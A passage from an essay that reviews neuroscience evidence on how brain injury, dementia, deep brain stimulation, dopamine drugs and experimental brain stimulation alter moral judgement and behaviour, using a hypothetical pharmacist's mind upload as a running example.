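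The patients judged accidents, successful attacks and innocent acts much as the others did, but they were far more lenient towards failed attempts. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, whereas most people condemn a would-be poisoner at least as strongly as someone who poisons a friend by mistake. The patients still rated failed attempts as worse than innocent acts, so they had understood what the poisoner intended. Young and colleagues think the intention did not disturb them because it was invisible and nobody was hurt. This explanation fits other experiments on such patients, although nobody measured the patients' emotions in this one.

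A copy with the same defect could be a dangerous colleague. If a technician tried to steal morphine but found the cabinet locked, Ingrid's upload might see no reason to report him because he had harmed no one. It would still know that stealing morphine is wrong, and would say so if asked.

These patients still show emotion in some situations. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple loss of emotion cannot explain the results of both the game and the dilemmas, and adds that the game involves real money while the dilemmas have no consequences. An upload might similarly be indifferent to someone's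 pain but furious when insulted.

Brain imaging gives another reason not to rely on dilemmas alone. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined 50 articles about healthy people. Judging dilemmas and judging straightforward wrongs engaged some of the same regions. However, straightforward wrongs engaged the left ventromedial area more, while dilemmas engaged more of the areas associated with handling conflict and working out what other people think. Yet adults with ventromedial damage still condemn the most obvious wrongs, so a region can be active during a judgement without being necessary for it.

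### Learning a moral code and keeping one

The patients with ventromedial damage described so far grew up with healthy brains. Anderson, Bechara and Damasio (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, describe two young adults who suffered brain damage in infancy. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a brain tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable homes with attentive parents, and their siblings turned out normally.

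By the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied constantly and abused other people, and later she was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The boy grew up to lie, steal and sometimes assault people. Neither expressed any guilt. Their intelligence was normal, but when the researchers asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a child of ten might. People who suffer similar damage as adults can usually discuss such a question sensibly. They often manage their own affairs badly, but they rarely steal or attack anyone.

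This contrast suggests that people need certain emotional reactions to learn a moral code, but can keep much of the code if they lose those reactions later. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry and hears an adult's disapproval. If neither bothers her, she has little reason to stop grabbing toys. Hall's theory that people are born with a disposition to learn moral codes can explain why two children with good homes failed to learn one. But they may have lacked a more general ability to learn from bad consequences. Such a deficit would explain the stealing, and also why, in a card game, both patients kept choosing the decks that paid well at first but lost money in the long run.

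Two patients with different injuries are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but a later study from the same university suggests the same conclusion. Riehl (2014), in *Arrested development*, reports that people who suffered ventromedial damage at age 16 or earlier were more willing than others to approve of selfish acts, such as lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss. Those injured before age five approved most often, while those injured as adults hardly differed from healthy people. The patients injured early also approved of most acts that broke a rule to help somebody else, such as lying to protect people from harm. They seemed to value other people's welfare but give it too little weight relative to their own.

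Early damage did more harm here, even though young children often recover from brain injuries better than adults do. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* offers two possible reasons. Other parts of the brain may need signals from this area to develop properly, or people injured as adults may be able to draw on what they learned before the injury.

The laboratory would scan Ingrid as an adult, with her moral code already in place. If her upload had a fault in this area, the adult cases suggest that it would still refuse to rob patients. It might have more trouble with questions that no human has grown up with, such as what it owes to another copy of itself, because it would have to learn the answers without the feelings from which Ingrid learned her moral code. This is conjecture, because none of these studies tested whether adults with ventromedial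 damage could learn a new moral rule.

### Psychopathy and knowing right from wrong

People with psychopathy show little empathy or remorse, usually from an early age, although their ordinary brain scans tend to look normal. According to Riehl, their judgements resemble those of patients with early ventromedial damage. People with psychopathy often understand that others condemn what they do, but it is less clear whether they understand why.

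In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair asked offenders about two kinds of bad behaviour. Most children recognise that hitting someone would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because of a rule. Blair's psychopathic offenders treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the rules said, possibly because they wanted to seem reformed. They were also less likely than other offenders to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

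Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, asked prisoners to pick out the acts on a list that most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them. The researchers told the prisoners how many such acts there were, so that condemning everything gave no advantage. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, though some components of the score predicted mistakes.

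The most likely explanation is that most people with psychopathy can identify moral wrongs but care little about them. They could probably pass some of Hills's tests of moral understanding, but would do worst where a good answer depends on treating the victim's suffering as a serious reason. Dishaw's first hedge fund manager, who could explain why his plan was wrong but gave that fact no weight, has a similar problem. A laboratory that only asked an upload to sort right acts from wrong ones would therefore miss this serious fault.

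### Frontotemporal dementia

A stroke or an accident changes a person suddenly, while dementia does so over years. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which begins in the front and sides of the brain, often affects manners, sympathy and self-control before it noticeably affects memory. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies of how such diseases affect moral judgement, 12 of which included patients with this form of dementia.

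These patients tend to accept harming one person to save several, as people with ventromedial damage do. They are also too lenient towards failed attempts to do harm. In one study, 21 patients judged people who had caused harm by accident more harshly than 19 healthy people did, an error that the patients with ventromedial damage did not make. The 21 patients seemed to have trouble combining what someone intended with what happened.

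People with Alzheimer's disease usually remain averse to harming others, even as their memory and reasoning decline. Alzheimer's damages the hippocampus early, so this is compatible with the reluctance that McCormick and colleagues found. Moral reasoning also seems to survive fairly well in Parkinson's disease, apart from the effects of treatment. The same seems true of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement, unless the disease spreads to the frontal and temporal lobes. But the review included only one study each of Parkinson's and ALS.

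Capitani and colleagues rated 11 of the 17 studies as strong by their own criteria. They left out studies that looked only at cheating or dishonesty, so the review is mainly about patients' judgements and provides much less evidence about their conduct, which is usually what matters to families.

### Still the same person?

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 relatives and friends, mostly spouses, about a patient they knew well who had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. They described the patient's symptoms, rated how much each of 64 traits had changed, and answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. Of the 64 traits, the analysis used the 15 most closely related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, and the 15 least related to it, such as curiosity and humour.

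People rated how much they felt that patients were still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average rating was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar extent, so general disability does not explain the difference.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed, holding the others constant. If one patient's moral traits had changed by one standard deviation more than another's, the first patient's identity seemed to have changed by 0.73 standard deviations more. The equivalent figure for language problems was 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect. Strohminger says in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits,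 Not Memory* that people can become unrecognizable when their moral faculties fail.

The finding about morality is stronger than the finding about memory. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, about half that of moral change. It was not statistically significant, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of that size. The same relatives also supplied both sets of ratings, and a wife may describe her husband as less honest and less kind because she feels that she has lost him. This bias is less of a problem for the comparison between diseases, because relatives' feelings did not determine the diagnoses.

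Ingrid's daughter might therefore forgive an upload that had forgotten her childhood, but feel that one with every memory and no compassion was a stranger. The comparison is imperfect because the patients all still had their own faces and bodies. The daughter's feelings also would not show that the copy was accurate, because a replica with Ingrid's warm manner might seem more like her than a damaged upload that actually remembered the stolen morphine.

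### Injuries and copying errors

An injury usually destroys some tissue and leaves the rest working. A faulty upload might have the same small fault everywhere, because its engineers left out a chemical signal or used the wrong rule for changing synapses. Drugs that briefly alter the brain chemistry of healthy volunteers may be a closer parallel to that kind of error. The patients had also had time to adapt. Those that Young and colleagues studied had lived with their injuries for 3 to 34 years, whereas an upload would have its faults from the moment it started running, with no time to adapt beforehand.

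Researchers rarely know what a patient's moral judgements were like before the damage. The makers of an upload could avoid this problem by testing Ingrid while she was alive. They might ask her about failed thefts, selfish temptations and the dying crewman, then repeat the questions some weeks later to see how steady her answers were. They could then ask the upload the same questions.

They should not rely on the upload to notice that it had changed. The woman who was injured in infancy blamed other people for her troubles and denied having any difficulties herself, and people with dementia are often unaware of their condition. Ingrid's colleagues at the pharmacy would be better judges, if they had known her well and the upload did not know when they were watching.

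## Moral change in people with brain implants or dopamine drugs

The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Gerdes criticized for predicting that cyborgs would have their own morals, thinks the change would start in the brain. Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, sees little to worry about in pacemakers and artificial hips. But he argues that a brain that was part human and part machine would have a different foundation for all its thoughts, so its moral decisions would no longer be purely human. If a network then joined such brains, their owners might give up their individuality and might regard ordinary humans much as humans regard cows. In The Irish Times' *Where man and machine will meet*, he asks "why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?" He warned in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003) that cyborgs could act against humanity's interests.

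Warwick tested some of the technology on himself. Surgeons implanted an array of 100 electrodes, four millimetres square, in the median nerve of his arm. Signals sent through the nerve from an ultrasonic sensor gave him an extra sense. He also used the implant to drive a wheelchair, exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system, and control a robotic hand across the Atlantic while feeling the force on its fingertips.

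None of this could test his prediction about morals. The electrodes exchanged signals with a nerve in his arm, and the brain that interpreted them was the one he had before. None of the trials he lists measured moral judgement, and a single volunteer who had already predicted the result would have been a poor subject. A better test needs many people with devices that act on the brain itself. Patients with deep brain stimulators come closest, though they are ill, and their devices neither make them cleverer nor join them to a network. Doctors can also switch the device off and compare the same person in both states, which is a great advantage over studying patients with brain injuries.

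### Who sets the voltage

A surgeon places two or more electrodes, each just over a millimetre thick, deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator below the collarbone. For Parkinson's disease, the target is usually the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), it may be the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Each electrode has several contacts, and the clinic chooses which ones to use and the strength of the pulses. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, put the number of people with such electrodes at more than 35,000, nearly all treated for movement disorders.

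Some patients can adjust the stimulation within limits set by the clinic, but few have nearly as much control as Ingrid has over her imagined implant. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) points out that people on medication can cut the dose or stop whenever they like, whereas people with stimulators depend largely on a doctor.

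A small adjustment to a brain implant can greatly change behaviour. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man who was filmed while clinicians changed his settings. He was calm until they added 2.5 volts at one contact on the left side of his brain. He immediately felt ecstatic, paced about, grabbed a female examiner by the leg, and swung his arms as if conducting an orchestra. His score on a mood questionnaire, where lower means happier, fell from 43 to −4, then rose to 46 at his usual settings. His disease and morning dose of medication had not changed, so the stimulation was almost certainly responsible. He rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, so that rating alone would not have shown how differently he was treating other people.

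### A sound mind or a working body

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a Dutch man of 62 who had received brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease three years earlier. It allowed him to move but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make his own decisions, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement came back, but he could not get out of bed. No setting in between gave him both mobility and sound judgement, so he had to decide which of the two states to live in.

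He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move tolerably well. The doctors asked him to choose with the stimulator off, because they considered him competent then. He chose the psychiatric ward, so they had him legally committed to a chronic ward.

He resembles a Gandhi who accepts the pill in that he knew what he did when manic and chose to become that person again. But he also chose a ward where his manic self would have fewer chances to do harm. The ward acted as a Schelling fence guarded by other people, whether or not he thought of it that way. Ingrid could do something similar by giving a colleague the keys to the drug store before she turned down her distress. His control was much cruder than hers, because he could not choose his mood and his movement separately.

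In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) propose that doctors use the reversibility of stimulation to check patients' decisions. If a treatment could strongly affect what a patient prefers, and doctors can temporarily suspend its effects, they should check the decision with and without those effects. A preference that stays the same in both states is more likely to be the patient's own.

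The check is less helpful when a patient's judgments in the two states differ, because somebody must then decide which one counts. The Dutch doctors had good reason to trust the man's judgment without stimulation over his judgment while manic. It would be much harder to justify trusting a depressed patient only when the device was off and the despair had returned. The unstimulated state isn't a neutral standard in Parkinson's disease either, since the disease has also changed the brain. Still, the check would suit Ingrid well, because she could decide at her normal setting whether she wanted to be able to ignore a patient's pain. An upload could even run at both settings at once and let the two versions debate the question.

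### A little happier

The Dutch patient put up with his mania so that he could move. Other patients have asked for a change of mood for its own sake. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys was adjusting the stimulator of a young woman with OCD when one combination of settings made her very happy but did nothing for her compulsions. She asked him to keep those settings. He said that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and turned the device off.

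Schermer thinks this argument is too quick, because on some definitions of health a treatment that makes a patient happier also makes her healthier. She has other reasons for caution. Feeling good is not the same as having a good life, and neurosurgeons' time is scarce. A request made under stimulation may also not be autonomous. Ingrid would face the same problem whenever she adjusted her implant.

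Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with OCD and severe anxiety. After a battery change for the man's brain implant, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried a series of voltages and asked the man to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

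They settled on 3 volts, which left him about normal on both scales. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn it up because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, but Synofzik refused. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, their account of the case, Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins argue that doctors have no obligation to exceed the therapeutic level at a patient's request. They do not think raising someone's happiness is necessarily unethical, but they saw no good evidence that it would benefit this patient.

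The man made his request at 3 volts, when he felt fine, so it could not be dismissed as a product of euphoria, though he knew what 4 volts felt like. His wish is not unusual among such patients. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people, seven of whom had felt unusually elated for about two days after a change of settings. Most of the seven had enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found it a bit too much.

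A much older case suggests what might have happened if they had controlled the stimulation themselves. In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues describe a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus. According to Nautilus, doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain and given her a device to stimulate herself and adjust the current. The stimulation felt erotic, and she began spending whole days on it. She neglected her hygiene, lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She sought help only after two years and pressure from her family.

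Nobody intended to change how much this woman cared about her children, and she may still have loved them but had something more compelling to do. Either way, the effect on the children was much the same. We can't tell from one case in the 1980s how often this would happen. Unlike hers, Ingrid's implant relieves distress instead of producing pleasure, though people can come to depend on relief too.

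### Does stimulation change personality?

Striking cases like these have made many people think that stimulation often changes who a patient is. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the treatment's psychological effects, reports that candidates for surgery worry about this. Patients' own accounts are more mixed. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a study in which Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed Parkinson's patients about the treatment. Some felt that their character had deteriorated and that they were powerless to stop it. Others also felt changed, but felt that the treatment had restored parts of themselves that the illness had taken away. What patients reported seemed to depend partly on how they had seen themselves in relation to their illness before surgery.

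Gilbert later disputed the general claim that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) surveyed more than 1,535 articles and argued that the claim had become "an unchallenged narrative" in neuroethics, supported by very few studies of patients. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) list the lack of randomised trials among the main weaknesses of the evidence.

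In the best recent study, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease, each with a partner, relative or friend who knew them well. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their companions rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics then, and again six and twelve months after surgery.

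The patients' ratings rose on average. By six months, 23 patients reported a substantial increase in at least one of their three characteristics, and only four reported a substantial decrease. For characteristics like kindness or generosity, five patients reported a clear increase and none a clear decrease. For a mixed group of virtues that included integrity, humility and loyalty, seven ratings went up and one went down. The companions' ratings were similar.

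These results are reassuring about the particular fears patients had. But there was no comparison group, and people who have had brain surgery may hope to see an improvement. The method could also miss a new fault that nobody had feared, for example if a man who worried about losing his sense of humour kept it but became dishonest.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, obtained much gloomier answers from 17 patients with stimulators and their close relatives. They asked each person whether 44 characteristics of the patient had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began. Twelve patients reported becoming less outgoing, and 11 less conscientious. Fourteen relatives said the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. The scoring exaggerates such changes, because a trait counted as changed if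 the answers for it didn't add up to zero, so one altered characteristic out of eight or ten could be enough. Memory is also an unreliable guide to what someone was like several years earlier.

Eight patients thought their agreeableness, which includes helpfulness and trust, had increased, while seven relatives thought it had decreased (the paper's abstract gives four). *Becoming more oneself?* describes a similar disagreement in a study that tested 40 Parkinson's patients before surgery and three months after it. The patients became more impulsive, and their relatives also thought they had become worse at considering consequences before acting, but the patients had not noticed this second change. If Ingrid's implant made her less considerate, other people might notice before she did.

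### Device, drug, disease and recovery

Even a real change after surgery may not come from the electrodes. Doctors usually reduce a Parkinson's patient's dopamine drugs once the stimulator is working. The disease also continues to damage the brain, while the patient regains abilities and perhaps a social life. Comparing the same person before and after surgery can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the stimulation.

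Comparisons with other groups show the effect of the disease. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* found no significant difference in personality between Parkinson's patients with stimulators and patients who took only drugs, while both groups differed from healthy people. Scharfenort and colleagues also questioned 15 patients who had no electrodes but received levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, through a pump. Ten of the 15 said they had become less conscientious, about the same proportion as in the stimulator group. According to *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, one Australian study found that changes in personality were most pronounced when they accompanied the progress of the disease.

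Recovery is easiest to recognise in people treated for depression. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, one patient denies having changed but says "there are little sparks of who I used to be coming back". A caregiver says much the same of another patient, who had become more independent and started making plans. Being sociable again after years of illness is a large change in behaviour, but it is not a loss of moral heritage. In Merner's study, the gains in valued characteristics did not correlate with the improvement in movement, so patients were recovering more than physical ability.

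Researchers can isolate a device's effect by switching it on and off. Ponsi, Scattolin and colleagues describe one such study of moral judgements in *Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson’s disease* (2021). Patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus gave similar answers whether the current was on or off, and their answers were similar to those of patients without implants. This is the most direct evidence against Warwick's prediction so far, although it covers only moral judgements and one kind of device. The man who grabbed the examiner's leg might also have given acceptable answers to moral questions, and Ponsi and colleagues noted that research had yet to examine how stimulation affects moral behaviour.

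### Gambling and other compulsions

Dopamine drugs provide the strongest evidence that a treatment can change how people behave. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, which the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. Patients take levodopa to replace the dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which imitate it. Some patients start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

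In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found that 13.6% had at least one of four impulse control disorders: compulsive buying (5.7%), problem gambling (5.0%), binge eating (4.3%) and compulsive sexual behaviour (3.5%). Some patients had more than one. The overall rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among those who were not.

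A one-time survey misses people who develop an impulse control disorder later or have already recovered from one. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018) followed French patients for years in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. Of those who had no such disorder at the start, about 46% developed one within five years, including about 52% of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12% of those who never had. The disorders tended to fade after patients stopped the drug. People who take agonists for restless legs syndrome can develop the same compulsions, so the compulsions do not require Parkinson's disease.

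The drugs seem to make rewards more tempting. Ponsi and colleagues report that patients with these compulsions release more dopamine in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, when they see signs of a reward. This happens even when the reward is unrelated to their compulsion, as when a gambler sees a picture of food. A person could therefore keep all their moral beliefs and still behave worse because the temptation had grown. Dishaw's hedge fund manager who cannot resist the profit has a similar weakness.

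While some patients become more selfish, a few develop a compulsion to give away money and presents, which doctors have called reckless generosity. It can look like a virtue, but patients may give away money they need for rent. Someone who tried to make people more altruistic by adjusting dopamine might produce this compulsion instead of better judgement about who needs help.

### Unusually honest patients

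Parkinson's disease without these compulsions may have the opposite effect. Clinicians have long described a typical patient as industrious, cautious, law-abiding and rigidly moral, with these traits sometimes appearing years before the first tremor. Ponsi and colleagues reviewed the few experiments on whether such patients are also unusually honest. In one, patients predicted whether a picture would appear on the left or right of a screen, then reported whether they had been right, and they could earn money by lying. The patients claimed fewer wins than healthy people, which suggests they cheated less.

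This could be because they were less tempted by the money. But in other experiments, patients were bad at lying even when they were told to lie. In one, the patients who found lying hardest also had the least activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and self-control. People who tell the truth because lying is too difficult are reliable witnesses, but they are hardly more honest, because they do the right thing for the wrong reason, like Kant's self-interested shopkeeper.

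The evidence for dishonesty among patients who gamble is weaker. They scored higher than other patients on the lying scales of a personality questionnaire, but psychologists designed those scales to catch people who give an implausibly good account of themselves, and gamblers often have something to hide. No experiment in the review tested whether these patients cheat for money more than the others. Ponsi and colleagues add that many studies mixed patients on and off their medication, and that the lies in the experiments did not harm anyone.

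The results for moral judgement are also mixed. In one study, patients chose the selfish option more often than healthy people did in emotionally charged everyday dilemmas, although Parkinson's patients have a reputation for strictness. Researchers have also given dopamine drugs to healthy volunteers, which avoids the complications of disease. The results from patients are still a warning about uploads. An upload's engineers would have to decide how strongly its model of the reward system responded to temptation, and a mistake might make the upload reckless or overly scrupulous without changing its opinions about honesty.

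### Devices that read the brain

Surgeons have implanted the kind of electrode array that Warwick had in his arm into the brains of paralysed people. Warwick describes volunteers who used one to move a cursor, a robotic arm or, in one case, their own arm. A computer records the activity of some neurons and translates it into commands. There is little reason to expect this to change anyone's values, because the array only records neural activity, and users learn its effect by watching the cursor or arm move.

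A brain implant can affect how much control people feel they have. In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Gilbert and three colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants monitored their brains and warned them when a seizure was likely. The device gave some of them a greater sense of control, and one woman felt that it had become part of her. Others found it deeply distressing and felt that they had lost control. Patients with stimulators vary too. Those interviewed for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* were untroubled by having a machine in their heads. One called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. He did not feel lost or alienated, which is slight evidence against the idea that cyborgs will stop identifying with human beings.

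Adaptive stimulators both record brain activity and stimulate the brain. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved Medtronic's device for Parkinson's disease in early 2025. It adjusts the current automatically when it detects brain rhythms associated with stiffness and slow movement. The user does not choose each change and may not notice it.

The subthalamic nucleus, where many of these devices take their readings, is involved in more than movement. Ponsi and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients read statements and said whether they agreed. Slow rhythms in the nucleus strengthened more when a statement posed a moral conflict than when it did not. The researchers thought this reflected conflict in general, not morality in particular. Present devices mostly follow faster rhythms, but one that responded to the slower ones might change its output while its owner was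 struggling with a decision. If Ingrid had such a device, she might decide not to report a theft and never learn that the current had changed as she deliberated.

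## Experiments that alter moral choices

Patients with brain implants are ill, and their medication often changes along with the electrical stimulation. Researchers can avoid both problems by briefly altering the brains of healthy volunteers and comparing their moral choices with and without the alteration.

Experimenters change brain activity in several ways. In magnetic stimulation, a coil against the head creates weak electric currents in the brain tissue beneath it, which temporarily stop neurons there from firing normally. Electrical stimulation passes a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. A steady current should make neurons under the positive electrode more likely to fire and those under the negative electrode less likely, though this rule is unreliable outside the areas that handle movement and sensation. An alternating current is meant to synchronize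 the rhythms of different brain areas. Drugs act on the whole brain. In neurofeedback, people watch a live display of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

A good experiment also includes a fake treatment. Drug trials use a placebo. In fake electrical stimulation, the device often switches off after 30 seconds, so volunteers feel the initial itching but get almost no current.

### Excusing a failed attempt

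The patients with ventromedial damage were too lenient towards a woman who gives her friend sugar, believing it is poison. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) made healthy people similarly lenient by disrupting a different area. The right temporoparietal junction lies above and behind the right ear, and is very active when people think about what others believe or intend.

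The volunteers rated people's actions from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). Some had 25 minutes of magnetic stimulation before they began, and others had half-second bursts as they made each judgement. Medical Xpress' *Moral judgments can be altered by disrupting specific brain region* (2010) gives the example of a man who lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows to be unsafe, though she gets across unharmed. Volunteers judged such failed attempts more permissible when the stimulation was over the temporoparietal junction rather than a control site. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, said that the stimulation biased people's judgements without completely reversing them.

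The patients seemed to understand what the would-be poisoner intended but were not disturbed by it. The volunteers were presumably worse at taking intentions into account in the first place. If Ingrid's upload excused a technician who had tried and failed to steal morphine, it could have either fault, and the engineers could not tell from its answer which one to repair.

Young's two experiments were very small, with 8 and 12 participants. Later studies using electrical stimulation have broadly found that this area affects moral judgement, but their results differ on how. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* lists one in which suppressing the right junction while exciting the left reduced blame for failed attempts. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, point out that stimulation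 sometimes mainly affects judgements of failed attempts and sometimes mainly those of accidents.

Soutschek and Mattes combined the results of 94 papers in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*. Stimulating the temporo-parietal junction shifted moral judgements by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.57. If judgements follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group past about 64% of it. The average effect on empathy was only 0.17, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.44, so there may be no effect. This suggests that the area helps people work out what someone meant more than it makes them care about it, although the evidence on empathy came from only nine studies.

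### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

In a well-known dilemma, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless somebody pushes a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people say that pushing him would be wrong, though they would turn a switch to send the train towards one man instead of five. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues explain this with a dual-process theory, in which the thought of pushing someone causes an automatic aversion, while slower reasoning about the number of lives saved favours pushing. Greene connected this reasoning with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the upper, outer part of the front of the brain. If he is right, disrupting that area should make people more likely to refuse to push.

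Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, tested whether magnetic pulses to the brain change moral judgments in 17 people, one of whom they later excluded. Each volunteer read 64 stories, 25 of which involved harming someone directly. The researchers waited 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds after the question appeared, then delivered three pulses within about a third of a second. When the pulses hit the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after 2.5 seconds, people called the harmful act inappropriate about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% at the other three delays. In the other volunteers, pulses over the right temporoparietal junction affected answers about indirect harm instead.

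The evidence is limited for the remarkable claim that a moral decision can depend on half a second. Each person in a group of about eight answered only about six of the direct-harm dilemmas at each delay, so a rise of 20 percentage points is little more than one changed answer per person. Jeurissen and colleagues also tested four delays. If the pulses did nothing, four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

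Kuehne, Heimrath and colleagues (2015), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Left Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, had 54 people rate 11 dilemmas, once with real stimulation of that area and once with fake. In the half who had the positive electrode over the area, ratings of how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person were 12% lower with real stimulation. The negative electrode had no effect in the other half. The drop is the opposite of what the dual-process theory seems to predict, because exciting an area that supports reasoning should make people more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Kuehne and colleagues suggest that exciting the left side may have inhibited the right, or that the current may not have excited the area at all.

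Zheng, Lu and Huang (2018), in *tDCS Over DLPFC Leads to Less Utilitarian Response in Moral-Personal Judgment*, divided 100 people into five equal groups. On a scale where 10 meant completely inappropriate, people who had fake stimulation rated the direct-harm dilemmas 6.9 on average. The average was 8.5 among people whose right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was excited and left suppressed. Stimulation with the electrodes reversed had no effect, and neither did stimulation of the temporoparietal junction. The reported statistics imply 400 separate cases, so Zheng and colleagues appear to have treated each person's answers to four similar stories as if they came from four different people. This makes chance differences more likely to seem significant, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

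Zheng and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tassy and others, in which disrupting the right side with magnetic pulses made people more willing to sacrifice one person.

| Study | Intended effect on the dorsolateral area | Refusals to harm one person to save several |
|---|---|---|
| Jeurissen and colleagues | disrupt right | more, at one delay |
| Tassy and others | disrupt right | fewer |
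| Kuehne and colleagues | excite left | more |
| Zheng and colleagues | excite right, suppress left | more |
| Zheng and colleagues | excite left, suppress right | no change |

Disrupting the right side made people refuse more often in Jeurissen's experiment but less often in Tassy's. In Zheng's experiment, exciting it also made people refuse more often. The researchers have proposed explanations, such as that the area both controls emotions and combines them with rules. These may be correct, but an explanation that fits either result would not help Ingrid's doctor decide which way to turn a dial. Zheng and colleagues think the contradiction between Jeurissen's result and Tassy's may come from small samples, which seems the most likely explanation.

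### Giving away real money

Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, used choices that cost people money. Their laboratory had already found that in more altruistic people, fast rhythms at the front of the brain tended to be more closely in step with those in the parietal area further back. But this did not show that the synchrony made them altruistic.

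To find out, Hu and colleagues applied matching alternating currents to both areas at 72 cycles a second, and compared the effects with those of a 12-cycle current and a fake treatment. Each of 44 students made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, and the researchers paid out a random selection of these choices. The main analysis used only the choices in which helping the partner cost the student something.

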